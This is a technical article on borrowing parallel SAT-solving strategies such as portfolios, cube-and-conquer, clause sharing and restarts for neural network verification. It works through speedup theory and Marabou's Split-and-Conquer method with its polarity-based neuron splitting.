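# Parallel Strategies from SAT Solving in Neural Network Verification

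## Neural network verification and parallel SAT solving

Neural network verification means proving that a network satisfies a stated property on every input in some region, or finding an input that violates it. Testing checks only a sample of those inputs. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) gives two typical properties. A network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions should give sensible advice for every position and speed of an intruding plane, and a small change to any network's input should not cause a large change in its output.

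A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT solving is older than neural network verification, and researchers have worked since the mid-1990s on spreading the search over many processors. Several teams that build network verifiers have since borrowed their methods. When a borrowed method makes a verifier faster, the gain may come from the extra processors, a better way of dividing the problem, a search order that happened to reach the answer early, or a mixture of solvers with different strengths. Identifying the source takes some knowledge of how both SAT solvers and network verifiers work.

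### A small network and its query

Most of the verifiers in question handle networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs that number if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, two such neurons and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
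- y = h₁ + h₂

To prove that y never exceeds 2.5, a verifier searches for an allowed input with y above 2.5. The network together with this negated property forms the query. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Here the largest value y can reach is 2, so the query is unsatisfiable. If the property were "y never exceeds 1.5", the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample, since it gives y = 2. The two answers take very different amounts of work, because a single input proves a query satisfiable while a proof of unsatisfiability has to cover the entire region.

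A ReLU neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. At (1, 0) both neurons of the example are active, and at (0, 1) only h₁ is. If the phase of every neuron (active or inactive) were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear function, and checking the property would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But phases change from one part of the region to another. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* that a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and practical image networks have tens of thousands of neurons. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

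Verifiers avoid most of those combinations through bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each neuron, layer by layer. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper limit on y is correct but loose, because h₁ and h₂ cannot both equal 2 for the same input. Both hidden neurons are unstable, meaning that the known limits don't determine their phase. A neuron computing max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 3) would be stable because its weighted sum is always at least 1, so the verifier could treat it as linear.

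Better verifiers propagate linear expressions through the layers instead of numbers. When a weighted sum z lies between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1. Replacing both neurons with this bound gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This improves on 4 but is still above the 2.5 needed.

The verifier now splits on whether h₁ is active. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, so that case is closed. If h₁ is active, y equals x₁ + x₂ + h₂, and the straight-line bound on h₂ again gives at most 3, so the verifier splits this case on h₂. With h₂ inactive, y is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2, and with h₂ active, it is 2x₁, also at most 2. Every case is now closed, so the property holds. Splitting a query into cases, bounding each one, and splitting the undecided ones again is called branch and bound. Each case is a subproblem, consisting of the original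 query plus the constraints of its branch. SAT researchers call the same object a cube.

The example needed three final subproblems instead of the possible four because one branch closed early. If no branch closes early, the number doubles with every unstable neuron, so thirty unstable neurons give about a billion subproblems. The running time thus depends on how tight the bounds are and on the branching heuristic, the rule that picks what to split next. Tighter bounds can also make a split unnecessary. In a four-neuron example by Duong and colleagues, linear programming raises the lower bound on one neuron from −0.16 to 0, which shows that the neuron is always active and halves the number of possible cases.

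A verifier can also split the inputs. In the example, splitting the range of x₁ at 0 and then the upper half at 0.5 proves the property with three subproblems, without explicitly fixing either neuron's phase. This kind of split has no equivalent in SAT solving, where every variable has only two values.

### How a SAT solver searches

A SAT solver takes a formula written as a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and looks for values that make every clause true. For example, a formula might have four clauses: (not a, or b), (not a, or c), (not b, or not c), and (a, or d). The solver starts by guessing a variable's value, which is called a decision. If it sets d to true, no other values are forced. If it then sets a to true, the first two clauses force b and c to be true. Working out these forced values is called propagation. But the third clause forbids b and c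 from both being true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

Modern solvers trace the conflict back to its cause instead of only undoing the last guess. Here b and c both follow from a alone, so the solver records a new clause, "not a". This learned clause follows from the original formula, so it is valid everywhere in the search, not only in the branch where the solver found it. The solver then jumps back past the irrelevant guess about d, sets a to false, propagates d to true from the fourth clause, and finishes after one more guess about b. If a conflict arises with no guesses in force, the formula is unsatisfiable.

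From time to time, the solver also restarts. It drops all its guesses but keeps the learned clauses, so that it can use them while searching in a different order. It also deletes old learned clauses when there are too many. The whole procedure is called conflict-driven clause learning.

Asín, Olate and Ferres (2018) report in *Cache Performance Study of Portfolio-Based Parallel CDCL SAT Solvers* that propagation takes about 90% of a typical solver's running time, and that solver designers have made each step very fast. The solver watches only two literals in each clause and rechecks the clause only when one of them becomes false, so most clauses need no work at most steps.

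### Portfolios, splitting and clause sharing

The simplest way to use many processors is a portfolio, which runs several solvers, or several configurations of one solver, on the same formula and takes the first answer. This works because different strategies suit different families of formulas. The solver ppfolio, a short script that ran the previous year's best sequential solvers side by side, won in the parallel track of the 2011 SAT Competition (Iser and Schreiber, 2025, *Practical SAT Solving*, university lecture). The competition no longer admits pure portfolios.

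A pure portfolio can at best equal the virtual best solver, a hypothetical solver that uses the portfolio's fastest member on each formula. In practice it may do worse, since the members compete for memory. Asín and colleagues changed the portfolio solver Plingeling so that every thread performed exactly the same search on its own copy of the data. Ten threads on ten cores should then take as long as one. On a single ten-core chip they took between 21% and 200% longer, and the slowdown disappeared when the researchers placed the threads on separate chips.

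Search-space splitting gives each worker a different part of the search. Early solvers split the search while it was running. In PSATO, from 1996, a leader handed out work as guiding paths. A guiding path lists the guesses that lead to a point in the search tree and marks which of them still have an unexplored opposite branch, so the leader can split off an open branch and pass it to an idle worker. Iser and Schreiber describe two ways splitting can fail. One half may be trivial and the other as hard as the original, so workers spend their time exchanging trivial jobs. Or both halves may be as hard as the original, which doubles the work.

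Heule, Kullmann and colleagues introduced cube-and-conquer in *Cube and Conquer*. The method splits the search space in advance into thousands or millions of cubes, far more than there are workers, so that no worker is likely to run out of jobs. *Smart Cubing for Graph Search* (2025) shows how splitting produces the cubes. Splitting on a variable x gives two formulas, one with x true and one with x false. Splitting only the formula with x false on y leaves three cubes: x; not x and y; and not x and not y. Ordinary clause-learning solvers then work through the cubes one by one.

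Cube-and-conquer depends heavily on which variables the solver splits on, and it chooses them by lookahead. For each candidate variable, the solver tries both values, propagates, measures how far each half of the formula shrinks, and combines the two measurements into a score. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026) uses one such score, rs + r + s, to train a language model to choose splits. Here r and s, each between 0 and 1, measure how easy the two halves have become. Halves rated 0.5 and 0.5 score 1.25, while halves rated 0.9 and 0.1 score only 1.09, so the product term favours balance. On 100 competition formulas, the best fixed rule tested in the paper solved 53 over five attempts. AlphaMapleSAT, a solver that runs a much longer search over possible splits for each formula, solved 56 in a run. This modest gain came purely from choosing splits more carefully.

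*AlphaMapleSAT* (2024) contrasts the global view of lookahead with the very local search of clause learning, which is why lookahead, rather than the clause-learning solver, chooses the splits. Lookahead takes more computation per choice but produces better splits. The best-known success of cube-and-conquer is a problem about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups with no triple entirely in one group, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. They split the formula into a million cubes and those into billions of smaller ones, and 800 cores finished the work in about two days. A single solver handled all the small cubes from one large cube in sequence, keeping its learned clauses from one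 to the next. Heule and colleagues also report that cube-and-conquer beats plain clause learning on such problems even on one core, so part of the gain does not come from parallel hardware.

Clause sharing lets workers exchange the clauses they learn, so once one worker has shown that a combination of guesses fails, the others need not explore it. ManySAT, from 2009, ran four hand-made configurations and shared clauses of up to eight literals. For years researchers treated sharing as a supplement to portfolios or splitting. *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere) argues that it is a form of parallelism in its own right, and its experiments support this. The solver MallobSat was run on 768 cores and 396 formulas with every deliberate difference between the threads switched off. It solved 322 formulas, against 324 with different random seeds and starting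 values. Small timing differences meant that clauses reached the threads at different moments, which was enough to make their searches diverge.

Adding cores helped, but with diminishing returns. On a second set of 400 formulas, the streamlined solver solved 294 on 48 cores and 334 on 3,072 cores. This 64-fold increase in cores raised its average wall-clock speedup over the sequential solver Kissat from 8.4 to 26.7. A mixture of three different solvers did about as well on 3,072 cores, solving 335. Much of its strength came from 17 unsatisfiable formulas that one of the three, Lingeling, solved in under a second using reasoning that the others lack. So a portfolio of different solvers can still help when they share clauses, though the benefit is concentrated in a few families of formulas.

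### Which designs win SAT competitions

Clause sharing has led the recent parallel competitions. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists MallobSat first in the parallel track with 337 of 400 formulas solved, PL-PRS-Kissat second with 334 and PRS-SC25-SBVA third with 331, under a wall-clock limit of 1,000 seconds. MallobSat won mainly on unsatisfiable formulas, while PL-PRS-Kissat ranked ahead of it on satisfiable ones. The other two solvers come from families that Schreiber and colleagues class as clause-sharing portfolios, but MallobSat was barely a portfolio by then. *MallobSat naps in the SAT Competition 2025* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere, 2025) describes its design, nicknamed "not a portfolio solver", as 60 near-identical Kissat threads that exchange clauses, plus four threads that use local search to look for a satisfying assignment.

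SAtRes, the Karlsruhe research group that develops MallobSat, notes in *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) that the 2025 competition had no cloud track for very large numbers of processors, where MallobSat had scored best since 2020. The track returned in 2026. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), its solver won the 32-core parallel track by solving 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each, against 282 for the runner-up. In the 800-core cloud track it solved 301 within 200 seconds each, but no other entrant qualified, so that result is little evidence of how it compares with rival designs.

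The wider margin in 2026 may be due more to preprocessing than to parallel search. In *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) kept the nearly uniform clause-sharing threads and added Satsuma, a program that finds symmetries in a formula and adds clauses that rule out redundant symmetric solutions. Kissat's preprocessing then simplifies the modified formula, and the solver threads search the result. The winner of that year's sequential track also used Satsuma.

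Splitting solvers are absent from the top of these rankings, but Iser and Schreiber still call cube-and-conquer the state of the art for hard combinatorial problems. A competition uses hundreds of formulas from many fields and short time limits, so solvers that do well on many kinds of formula rank highest. A splitting solver can still be the fastest on a single formula. In *Cubing for Tuning*, Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2026) report a formula for checking a multiplier circuit that plain cube-and-conquer solved in 243 seconds, the clause-sharing solver Painless in 1,088 seconds and sequential Kissat in 5,279 seconds. They chose this formula as a showcase, and researchers already knew that it suits cubing.

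### Where verification differs from SAT solving

Like a SAT solver, a neural network verifier can run a portfolio or give subproblems to different workers. The verifier Marabou gives subproblems to workers and splits a subproblem again if a worker fails to solve it in time. Bad splits are a problem, as they are in SAT solving. Wu and colleagues observed in 2020 that, for many possible splits of a network query, one or both halves take about as long to solve as the original, or longer.

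A single step takes far more computation in a verifier than in a SAT solver. A SAT solver's propagation step touches a handful of clauses. A verifier's bounding step passes through the layers of the network, and for a network with a million weights a full pass takes at least a million multiplications. Some verifiers also solve a linear program. Communication therefore takes relatively little time, because a subproblem is a short list of phases or input ranges that a worker may then spend seconds or minutes on. Lookahead is slow, however, since trying every unstable neuron would take two bounding passes for each. The two also suit different hardware. Bound propagation is mostly matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors (GPUs) are designed to do quickly. SAT solving accesses memory irregularly, and Schreiber and colleagues cite an attempt to move its preprocessing to GPUs that made one central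 step, variable elimination, only about 1.5 times as fast.

Continuous inputs also make verification different from SAT solving. Once a SAT solver has assigned every variable, it has either a solution or a conflict. When a verifier halves an input range, each half still contains infinitely many points, and the split may leave every neuron unstable. Splitting on neuron phases terminates because there are finitely many neurons, but each complete set of phases still leaves a linear program to solve. However, a verifier can run the network on an input from the region at any time, and an output that violates the property ends the search. Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, are an exception because, with suitably encoded inputs, they translate into a Boolean formula that a parallel SAT solver can solve directly.

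The two fields differ most in learning. Many branch-and-bound verifiers record only that a subproblem is closed. Some, including the one by Duong and colleagues, also learn clauses over neuron phases. In the small network above, suppose a verifier splits on h₂ first and then closes the case "h₂ active, h₁ inactive". If it detects that the bound needed only "h₁ inactive", it can learn "h₁ must be active" and skip the case "h₂ inactive, h₁ inactive". A verifier that does not look for the cause excludes only one leaf. Its workers have no clauses to exchange, so it cannot use clause sharing, the design that wins SAT competitions. Such verifiers can borrow only portfolios and splitting, and how much they gain from splitting depends on the quality of the splits.

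## What theory says about parallel speedups

Suppose a verifier splits an unsatisfiable query into two subproblems and gives one to each of two workers. It can report that the property holds only after both workers finish, so the wall-clock time is that of the slower one. Wu and colleagues give an example in which splitting a query on one neuron produces subproblems of 10 and 300 seconds, while splitting it on another produces subproblems of 150 and 160 seconds. Both splits require 310 seconds of CPU time in total. With the first split, two workers finish in 300 seconds, a wall-clock speedup of only 1.03 over one worker solving both subproblems in turn. With the second, they finish in 160 seconds, a speedup of 1.94.

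Extra workers do not help with the 10/300 split, because the wall-clock time cannot be shorter than the longest subproblem. The usual remedy is to split the long subproblem again. If it splits into four 75-second pieces, one worker can solve two of them while the other solves the remaining two and the 10-second subproblem, and both are done after 160 seconds.

The speedups above compare two workers with one worker on the same two subproblems, but a user cares more about the speedup over solving the query without a split. If the unsplit query takes 310 seconds and each half is as hard as the whole, two workers still take 310 seconds of wall-clock time and use 620 seconds of CPU time. One worker would need 620 seconds to solve both halves, so the comparison on the same subproblems gives a speedup of 2 even though splitting saves no wall-clock time.

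No general method can guarantee an even split of the search space. Cire, Kadioglu and Sellmann (2014) argue in *Parallel Restarted Search* that such a method could also count a problem's solutions, which computer scientists believe is strictly harder than deciding whether one exists.

### The two Split-and-Conquer theorems

Marabou's Split-and-Conquer method splits a subproblem again when the solver times out on it. It starts with N₀ subproblems and gives each solver call a time budget. Each timeout produces N new subproblems with a budget F times as large. Wu and colleagues state two theorems about the method.

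The first theorem is that Split-and-Conquer is sound (its answers are correct) and complete (it can settle any query) if the underlying solver is too and each partition covers every case. A subproblem only adds constraints, so a counterexample to it is also a counterexample to the original query. If the subproblems cover every case and none has a counterexample, the original query has none either. The algorithm also terminates if F is above 1 and some modest further assumptions hold.

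The condition on the solver matters because a solver that only halves input ranges and propagates straight-line bounds can't prove some true properties, such as "y never exceeds 2" for the small network from the previous section. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 1 − ε and 1, the solver's upper bound on y is 2 + ε/2, so the piece containing the corner (1, 1) stays undecided however small it gets. Splitting on the neurons' phases, as before, does prove the property.

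The second theorem is that fewer than 1/N of the solver calls time out when the query is unsatisfiable and N is no larger than N₀. The proof uses a tree whose root is the original query and in which each split node's children are its subproblems. If t nodes split and N₀ = N, the tree has Nt edges and, since a tree has one more node than edges, Nt + 1 nodes. Counting the root as a call that timed out, the fraction of timeouts is t/(Nt + 1), which is less than 1/N. A larger initial partition adds children without adding timeouts, so the fraction falls.

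The algorithm never runs the solver on the root. Without the root, t of the N₀ + Nt calls time out, a fraction below 1/N for any initial partition. The condition on N₀ is therefore needed only because the proof counts the root as a call.

However, the theorem limits the number of wasted calls, not the time they take. Suppose N₀ = N = 4, the first budget is 5 seconds and F = 1.5, all values that Wu and colleagues used in some runs. Suppose also that two of the four initial subproblems time out. Splitting them gives eight subproblems with budgets of 7.5 seconds, and one of these times out and is split into four more. That makes 3 timeouts in 16 calls, or 19%, which is within the theorem's 25%. But the timeouts take 5 + 5 + 7.5 = 17.5 seconds of CPU time. If the 13 solved calls take one second each, the timeouts take 57% of the total CPU time.

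With a growth factor of F = 1.5, the timeouts along any one branch add up to less than twice the budget of the next call on that branch. This limit is useful if the next call uses most of its budget. If the call needs only a second, the waste can be proportionally large, since five timeouts in a row take 66 seconds.

### When a counterexample exists

On a satisfiable query, the verifier can stop as soon as any worker finds a counterexample. Suppose the left half of a split takes 100 seconds to refute and the right half yields a counterexample after 2 seconds. One worker that starts on the left needs 102 seconds. Two workers, one on each half, need 2 seconds, which is a 51-fold wall-clock speedup from doubling the hardware. If the single worker had started on the right, it would also have needed 2 seconds, and adding a second worker would have given no speedup.

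Researchers call a speedup greater than the number of workers superlinear. A single processor can simulate n workers by switching between their tasks, which takes n times as long plus the time spent switching. In the example, one processor that changed halves every second would find the counterexample after 4 seconds. A factor of 25.5 in the speedup therefore comes from abandoning a bad search order, which needs no extra hardware, and a factor of 2 comes from the second processor. Cire and colleagues likewise conclude that the superlinear speedups reported for parallel tree search since the 1980s arose because the sequential algorithms were not as efficient as they could have been.

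### Heavy-tailed running times

Search order can matter far more than this in practice. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) added some randomness to backtracking solvers, mainly by breaking ties between equally promising choices at random, and ran them thousands of times on the same problem. One problem was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column. Half of the 10,000 runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks.

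A running time X has a heavy tail if the chance of a very long run decreases as a power of its length, P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α), with α between 0 and 2. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average running time does not converge as more runs are added. Gomes and colleagues estimated α for eight combinations of solver and problem and got values between 0.10 and 0.67. A real search is finite, so the power law must eventually stop holding, but on hard problems this happens only at running times too long to matter.

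They attribute this to a few critical variables that largely determine the rest. A solver that sets these variables well at the start finishes almost immediately, while one that sets them badly may search an exponentially large part of the tree that contains no solution. They found no heavy tails on unsolvable problems, which fits this explanation because there is no solution for a lucky choice to reach quickly.

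Restarts remove the heavy tail. If the solver abandons each run after a fixed number of backtracks and tries again with fresh random choices, the chance that it is still unfinished shrinks exponentially. A logistics planning problem that took the deterministic solver 108 minutes took 95 seconds on average with restarts, without parallel hardware. On this problem, about 2% of runs finished within 200 backtracks, while 70% needed more than 100,000. One processor that restarted every 200 backtracks would need at most 10,000 on average, so restarts alone would give a speedup of ten or more. This accounts for part of the apparent speedup in the hundreds from running fifty copies in parallel, where the chance that at least one finishes within 200 backtracks would be 64%.

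### Racing copies of a randomised solver

A race between n independent copies of a solver takes the minimum of n draws from the solver's running-time distribution. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (2012) uses this to predict parallel speedups from sequential runs. A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer but takes a random amount of time. If the running time is exponentially distributed, n copies are n times as fast on average. If every run takes at least some minimum time, the speedup is limited. Suppose each run spends 10 seconds on setup and then searches for an exponentially distributed time averaging 90 seconds. Ten copies take 10 + 9 = 19 seconds on average, a wall-clock speedup of 5.3, and the speedup cannot exceed 10 however many copies run.

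Racing can also fail completely. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) considers a program that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. If 100 processors race copies of it, the chance that none ever finishes is 37%. On average, one processor that restarts the program every second finishes in 100 seconds, and 100 processors that do the same finish in 1.6 seconds, a wall-clock speedup of 63. CPU time rises from 100 seconds to 158 because several copies sometimes succeed in the same second when only one is needed.

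If the distribution of running times is known in advance, the best strategy on one processor is to restart at the same cutoff every time, since a failed run gives no information about the next. For an unknown distribution, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman in 1993 proposed the cutoffs 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which take at most a logarithmic factor longer than the best strategy. Luby and Ertel studied the parallel case in 1994. According to Ashur and Har-Peled's summary of that work, the best parallel strategy seems hard to compute, a fixed cutoff is still optimal under certain assumptions, and running the 1993 sequence on every processor is optimal in theory. Cire and colleagues note that a 2011 paper corrected Luby and Ertel's analysis, and that the speedup over the best sequential fixed cutoff is always less than linear.

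They propose splitting a single copy of the sequence among the processors instead, giving each new cutoff to the processor that has done the least work so far. They prove that the speedup over sequential Luby restarts approaches the number of processors, p, as the search gets longer, provided the solver learns nothing between restarts. The guaranteed speedup grows slowly, though. If the longest cutoff so far is 2ᵏ, the parallel search takes at most 1/p + 1/(k + 1) of the sequential time. For eight processors and a cutoff of about a million, this guarantees a speedup of only 5.8.

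### When splitting slows a solver down

Variation in running time helps racing, because only the fastest run counts, but it hurts splitting when the formula is unsatisfiable, because every part has to finish. Hyvärinen, Junttila and Niemelä (2009), in *Partitioning Search Spaces of a Randomized Search*, worked out the consequences for two extreme kinds of split. An ideal split into n parts makes each part n times as easy as the whole. A void split leaves each part as hard as the whole, which can happen in SAT solving when the split fixes variables that the solver would almost never have considered.

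The table gives the expected wall-clock times from their formulas for a solver that takes either 100 or 300 seconds with equal probability, and so averages 200 seconds on one worker, assuming that the runs are independent and that communication takes no time.

| Design | 2 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Race copies, no split | 150 s | 101 s |
| Ideal split, unsatisfiable | 125 s | 37 s |
| Void split, unsatisfiable | 250 s | 299 s |
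| Ideal split, one part satisfiable | 100 s | 25 s |
| Void split, one part satisfiable | 200 s | 200 s |
| Ideal split, all parts satisfiable | 75 s | 13 s |
| Void split, all parts satisfiable | 150 s | 101 s |

On an unsatisfiable formula, a void split makes eight workers about 50% slower than one, because at least one of them will almost certainly take 300 seconds. As the number of parts grows, the expected time approaches the solver's maximum. Even an ideal split gives a speedup of only 5.3 on eight workers here, and the speedup is linear only if the running time does not vary. Racing never increases the expected time, but it can't reduce it below the solver's minimum, here 100 seconds. With enough workers, an ideal split is always faster than racing.

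How much racing helps depends on the formula. Hyvärinen and colleagues measured the running times of the solver MiniSat on individual formulas and calculated the expected time with eight independent copies. One formula's expected time fell from 623 seconds to 31, a superlinear speedup of 20. Another's fell only from 2,065 to 1,334, a speedup of 1.5, because it had no short runs. The calculation ignores contention for memory. A slowdown of 1.6, well within the range that Asín and colleagues measured, would cancel the gain on the second formula.

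Real splits fell between the two extremes. One unsatisfiable formula took 4,016 seconds on average. An ideal split into eight parts would have taken 760 seconds, but the real split took 2,598, slightly more than the 2,361 seconds calculated for racing eight copies. On another formula, splitting was clearly faster than racing, at 2,247 seconds against 4,031, but 64 parts were no faster than eight. These figures exclude the time spent producing the splits.

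Hyvärinen and colleagues also combined the two designs. With n workers, "safe partitioning" splits the formula into √n parts and races √n copies on each. "Repeated partitioning" makes √n independent splits into √n parts and uses the result of whichever split is fully solved first. For the 100-or-300-second solver with a void split, an unsatisfiable formula and four workers, safe partitioning takes 188 seconds on average and repeated partitioning 213, so only safe partitioning is faster than the single worker's 200. But with the real splits, repeated partitioning was usually faster. On a satisfiable formula with 64 workers, it took 840 seconds, against 2,265 for safe partitioning. The parts that contained the solution had expected times from 109 to 4,773 seconds, and making several splits raised the chance of getting an easy one.

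### Racing different solvers

A portfolio of different solvers can give a speedup without randomness. Suppose solver A takes 500 seconds on one query and 1 second on another, while solver B takes 1 second and 500. Either solver alone needs 501 seconds for both queries. Racing them on two processors takes 1 second per query, for a total of 2 seconds of wall-clock time and 4 of CPU time. This cuts CPU time about 125-fold. A single processor alternating between the solvers would save as much, so the saving comes from their complementary strengths.

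This gain depends entirely on different queries being hard for different solvers. If B instead took 600 seconds and 2 seconds, racing would take 501 seconds of wall-clock time, the same as A alone, and twice the CPU time. In general, k solvers that don't slow each other down match the virtual best solver in wall-clock time and use at most k times its CPU time. The portfolio's possible gain over any one member has no fixed limit.

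### Which assumptions hold for network verifiers

The rules about waiting for the slowest or fastest worker apply to any verifier whose workers run separately and exchange only final answers, whatever those workers compute. They do not cover workers that share learned clauses, because one worker's result can shorten another's search. They also fit GPUs poorly, because a GPU bounds a whole batch of subproblems together.

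The results on racing carry over less well to network verification because they assume that two runs on the same query take independent random times. A verifier that always splits the neuron with the highest score makes the same choices on every run, so racing identical copies gains nothing unless ties are broken randomly or each copy has different settings. Gomes and colleagues studied discrete problems, so their measurements are not direct evidence of heavy tails in network verification. They found heavy tails only on solvable problems, and Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern in network verification, where the order of case splits makes little difference on average for unsatisfiable queries but can matter a great deal for satisfiable ones. Large speedups from a lucky order should therefore occur mainly when a counterexample exists, and proofs that a property holds should benefit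 much less.

The theory of restarts is of little use on unsatisfiable queries if the verifier learns no clauses. A restart discards the subproblems already closed, and a deterministic verifier would then close the same ones again.

Void splits have a counterpart in networks. Suppose the small example had a third unstable neuron that fed into y with a weight of 0.001. Splitting on it would leave h₁ and h₂ unstable on both sides, and each side would still need the same three final subproblems, so the work would double. Splitting on ten such neurons first would multiply the work by 1,024. A good branching heuristic avoids these splits, but the bad splits that Wu and colleagues observed suggest that nearly void splits are common in practice.

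A verifier can, however, do better than the "ideal" split, which Hyvärinen and colleagues define as one that makes each of n parts exactly n times easier. Their limit of linear speedup on unsatisfiable formulas follows from that definition. Fixing one neuron's phase can tighten the bounds on many later neurons and make some of them stable, so a half can be much more than twice as easy as the whole. If a query that takes 310 seconds unsplit breaks into two halves of 60 seconds, one worker solves it in 120 seconds and two workers in 60. The speedup of 5.2 on two workers is superlinear even though the query is unsatisfiable, and it does not depend on luck. The better case split contributes a factor of 2.6 and the second worker a factor of 2.

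Satisfiable queries can fall under either of Hyvärinen and colleagues' cases, depending on the split. In the small network, the property "y never exceeds 1.5" is false. Splitting the range of x₂ at 0 leaves counterexamples in both halves, for example (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), so either worker can end the search by finding one. Splitting x₁ at 0 leaves counterexamples only where x₁ is positive, because y is at most 1 on the negative side. The worker on the negative side has no counterexample to find, so two workers beat one only if the single worker would have started on that side.

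## Splitting experiments in the Marabou verifier

Researchers at Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem lead the development of Marabou, an open-source verifier that runs on CPUs. When Wu and colleagues described its parallel mode, Split-and-Conquer, in 2020, they knew of only one other line of verifiers that used parallel computing, Neurify and its predecessor ReluVal. They adapted Split-and-Conquer from cube-and-conquer and tested different combinations of its parts on 680 queries. Some runs used identical hardware and differed only in how they split, so comparing them separates the effect of the splitting method from that of extra cores.

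### What each worker runs

Every worker runs Reluplex, a sequential procedure that extends the simplex method for linear programming. Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output. It first looks for values that satisfy the query's linear constraints, ignoring the rule that a neuron's output must equal the larger of zero and its weighted sum. Then it checks whether the neurons obey that rule. If a neuron has a weighted sum of −1 and an output of 1, for example, the solver can repair it by changing the output to 0 or the weighted sum to 1. It then returns to the simplex method.

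When the solver has repaired the same neuron a set number of times, normally 20, it splits on the neuron's phase instead. It waits because many neurons don't affect the property and may never need to be split. If the values satisfy the linear constraints and every neuron's activation constraint, they contain a counterexample. If the linear constraints have no solution in any of the cases created by splitting, the query is unsatisfiable.

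### The queue of subproblems

Split-and-Conquer starts with a queue of N₀ subproblems, each with a time budget of T₀. An idle worker takes the subproblem at the front and runs Reluplex on it. If the budget runs out, the worker divides the subproblem into N smaller ones and adds them to the back of the queue, each with a budget F times as long. Once the queue is empty and every worker is idle, the query is unsatisfiable.

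In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues set N to 4, F to 1.5 and N₀ to the number of processors, which was eight. They set T₀, in seconds, to 10% of the number of neurons in the network, which is 30 seconds for a network of 300 neurons. They chose these values with a grid search on a small subset of their queries. A smaller T₀ or F, or a larger N, makes the method split more eagerly. With an infinite T₀, it never splits beyond the first eight subproblems.

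These values limit the depth of splitting. On a 300-neuron network, the time budgets along one branch are 30, 45, 67.5 seconds and so on. Ten timeouts in a row take 3,400 seconds, so a one-hour limit allows at most ten. Dividing the query into eight takes three successive halvings, and dividing a subproblem into four after each timeout takes two, so a branch can have at most 23 of these splits. Reluplex makes further splits within each call.

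When a call times out, Marabou splits the subproblem. The new subproblems inherit only the constraints of their branch, not the solver's repaired values or the cases it had already closed.

### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

Marabou can divide a query by halving the range of one input. The simplest rule picks the input with the widest range. An older rule runs the network on many sample inputs before choosing, which takes considerable time. Both rules rely on bound propagation to identify neurons that have become stable within the narrower range, instead of fixing a neuron directly.

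Halving input ranges works when there are few inputs. For example, a first-layer neuron might weight all its inputs equally, with every input having an equally wide range. With five inputs, halving one narrows the range of the neuron's weighted sum by 10%, and the three halvings that produce eight subproblems narrow it by up to 30%. With 784 inputs, one per pixel of a small digit image, three halvings narrow it by 0.2%, and 24 along one branch by only 1.5%. Halving every input once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ subproblems. After a feasible number of halvings, hardly any neuron becomes stable, so each subproblem is about as hard as the original, as in the void split described in the previous section.

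Splitting on a neuron's phase avoids this problem. At least one neuron becomes stable in each subproblem, no matter how many inputs the network has, and the new constraint may also stabilise neurons in later layers. But choosing which neuron to split on is difficult, because a network may have hundreds of unstable ones.

### Polarity

The ideal choice would be a neuron whose two halves are both much easier than the whole. Working that out for every neuron would be slow, so Wu and colleagues use a cheap substitute that needs only the bounds the verifier already has. If a neuron's weighted sum lies between a and b, with a below 0 and b above 0, its polarity is

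p = (a + b) / (b − a).

Polarity lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 when the bounds are symmetric around zero. The active half of a split keeps the fraction b/(b − a) of the neuron's range, which equals (1 + p)/2, and the inactive half keeps the rest. For bounds of −2 and 1, polarity is (−2 + 1)/(1 + 2) = −1/3, so the active half keeps one third of the range and the inactive half keeps two thirds.

A neuron with bounds of −0.1 and 3 has a polarity of 0.94. The active case keeps 97% of the range, so its subproblem is nearly the original query, while the inactive case is probably trivial. Splitting on this neuron resembles the split into 10 and 300 seconds from the previous section. The branching heuristic therefore picks the neuron whose polarity is closest to 0.

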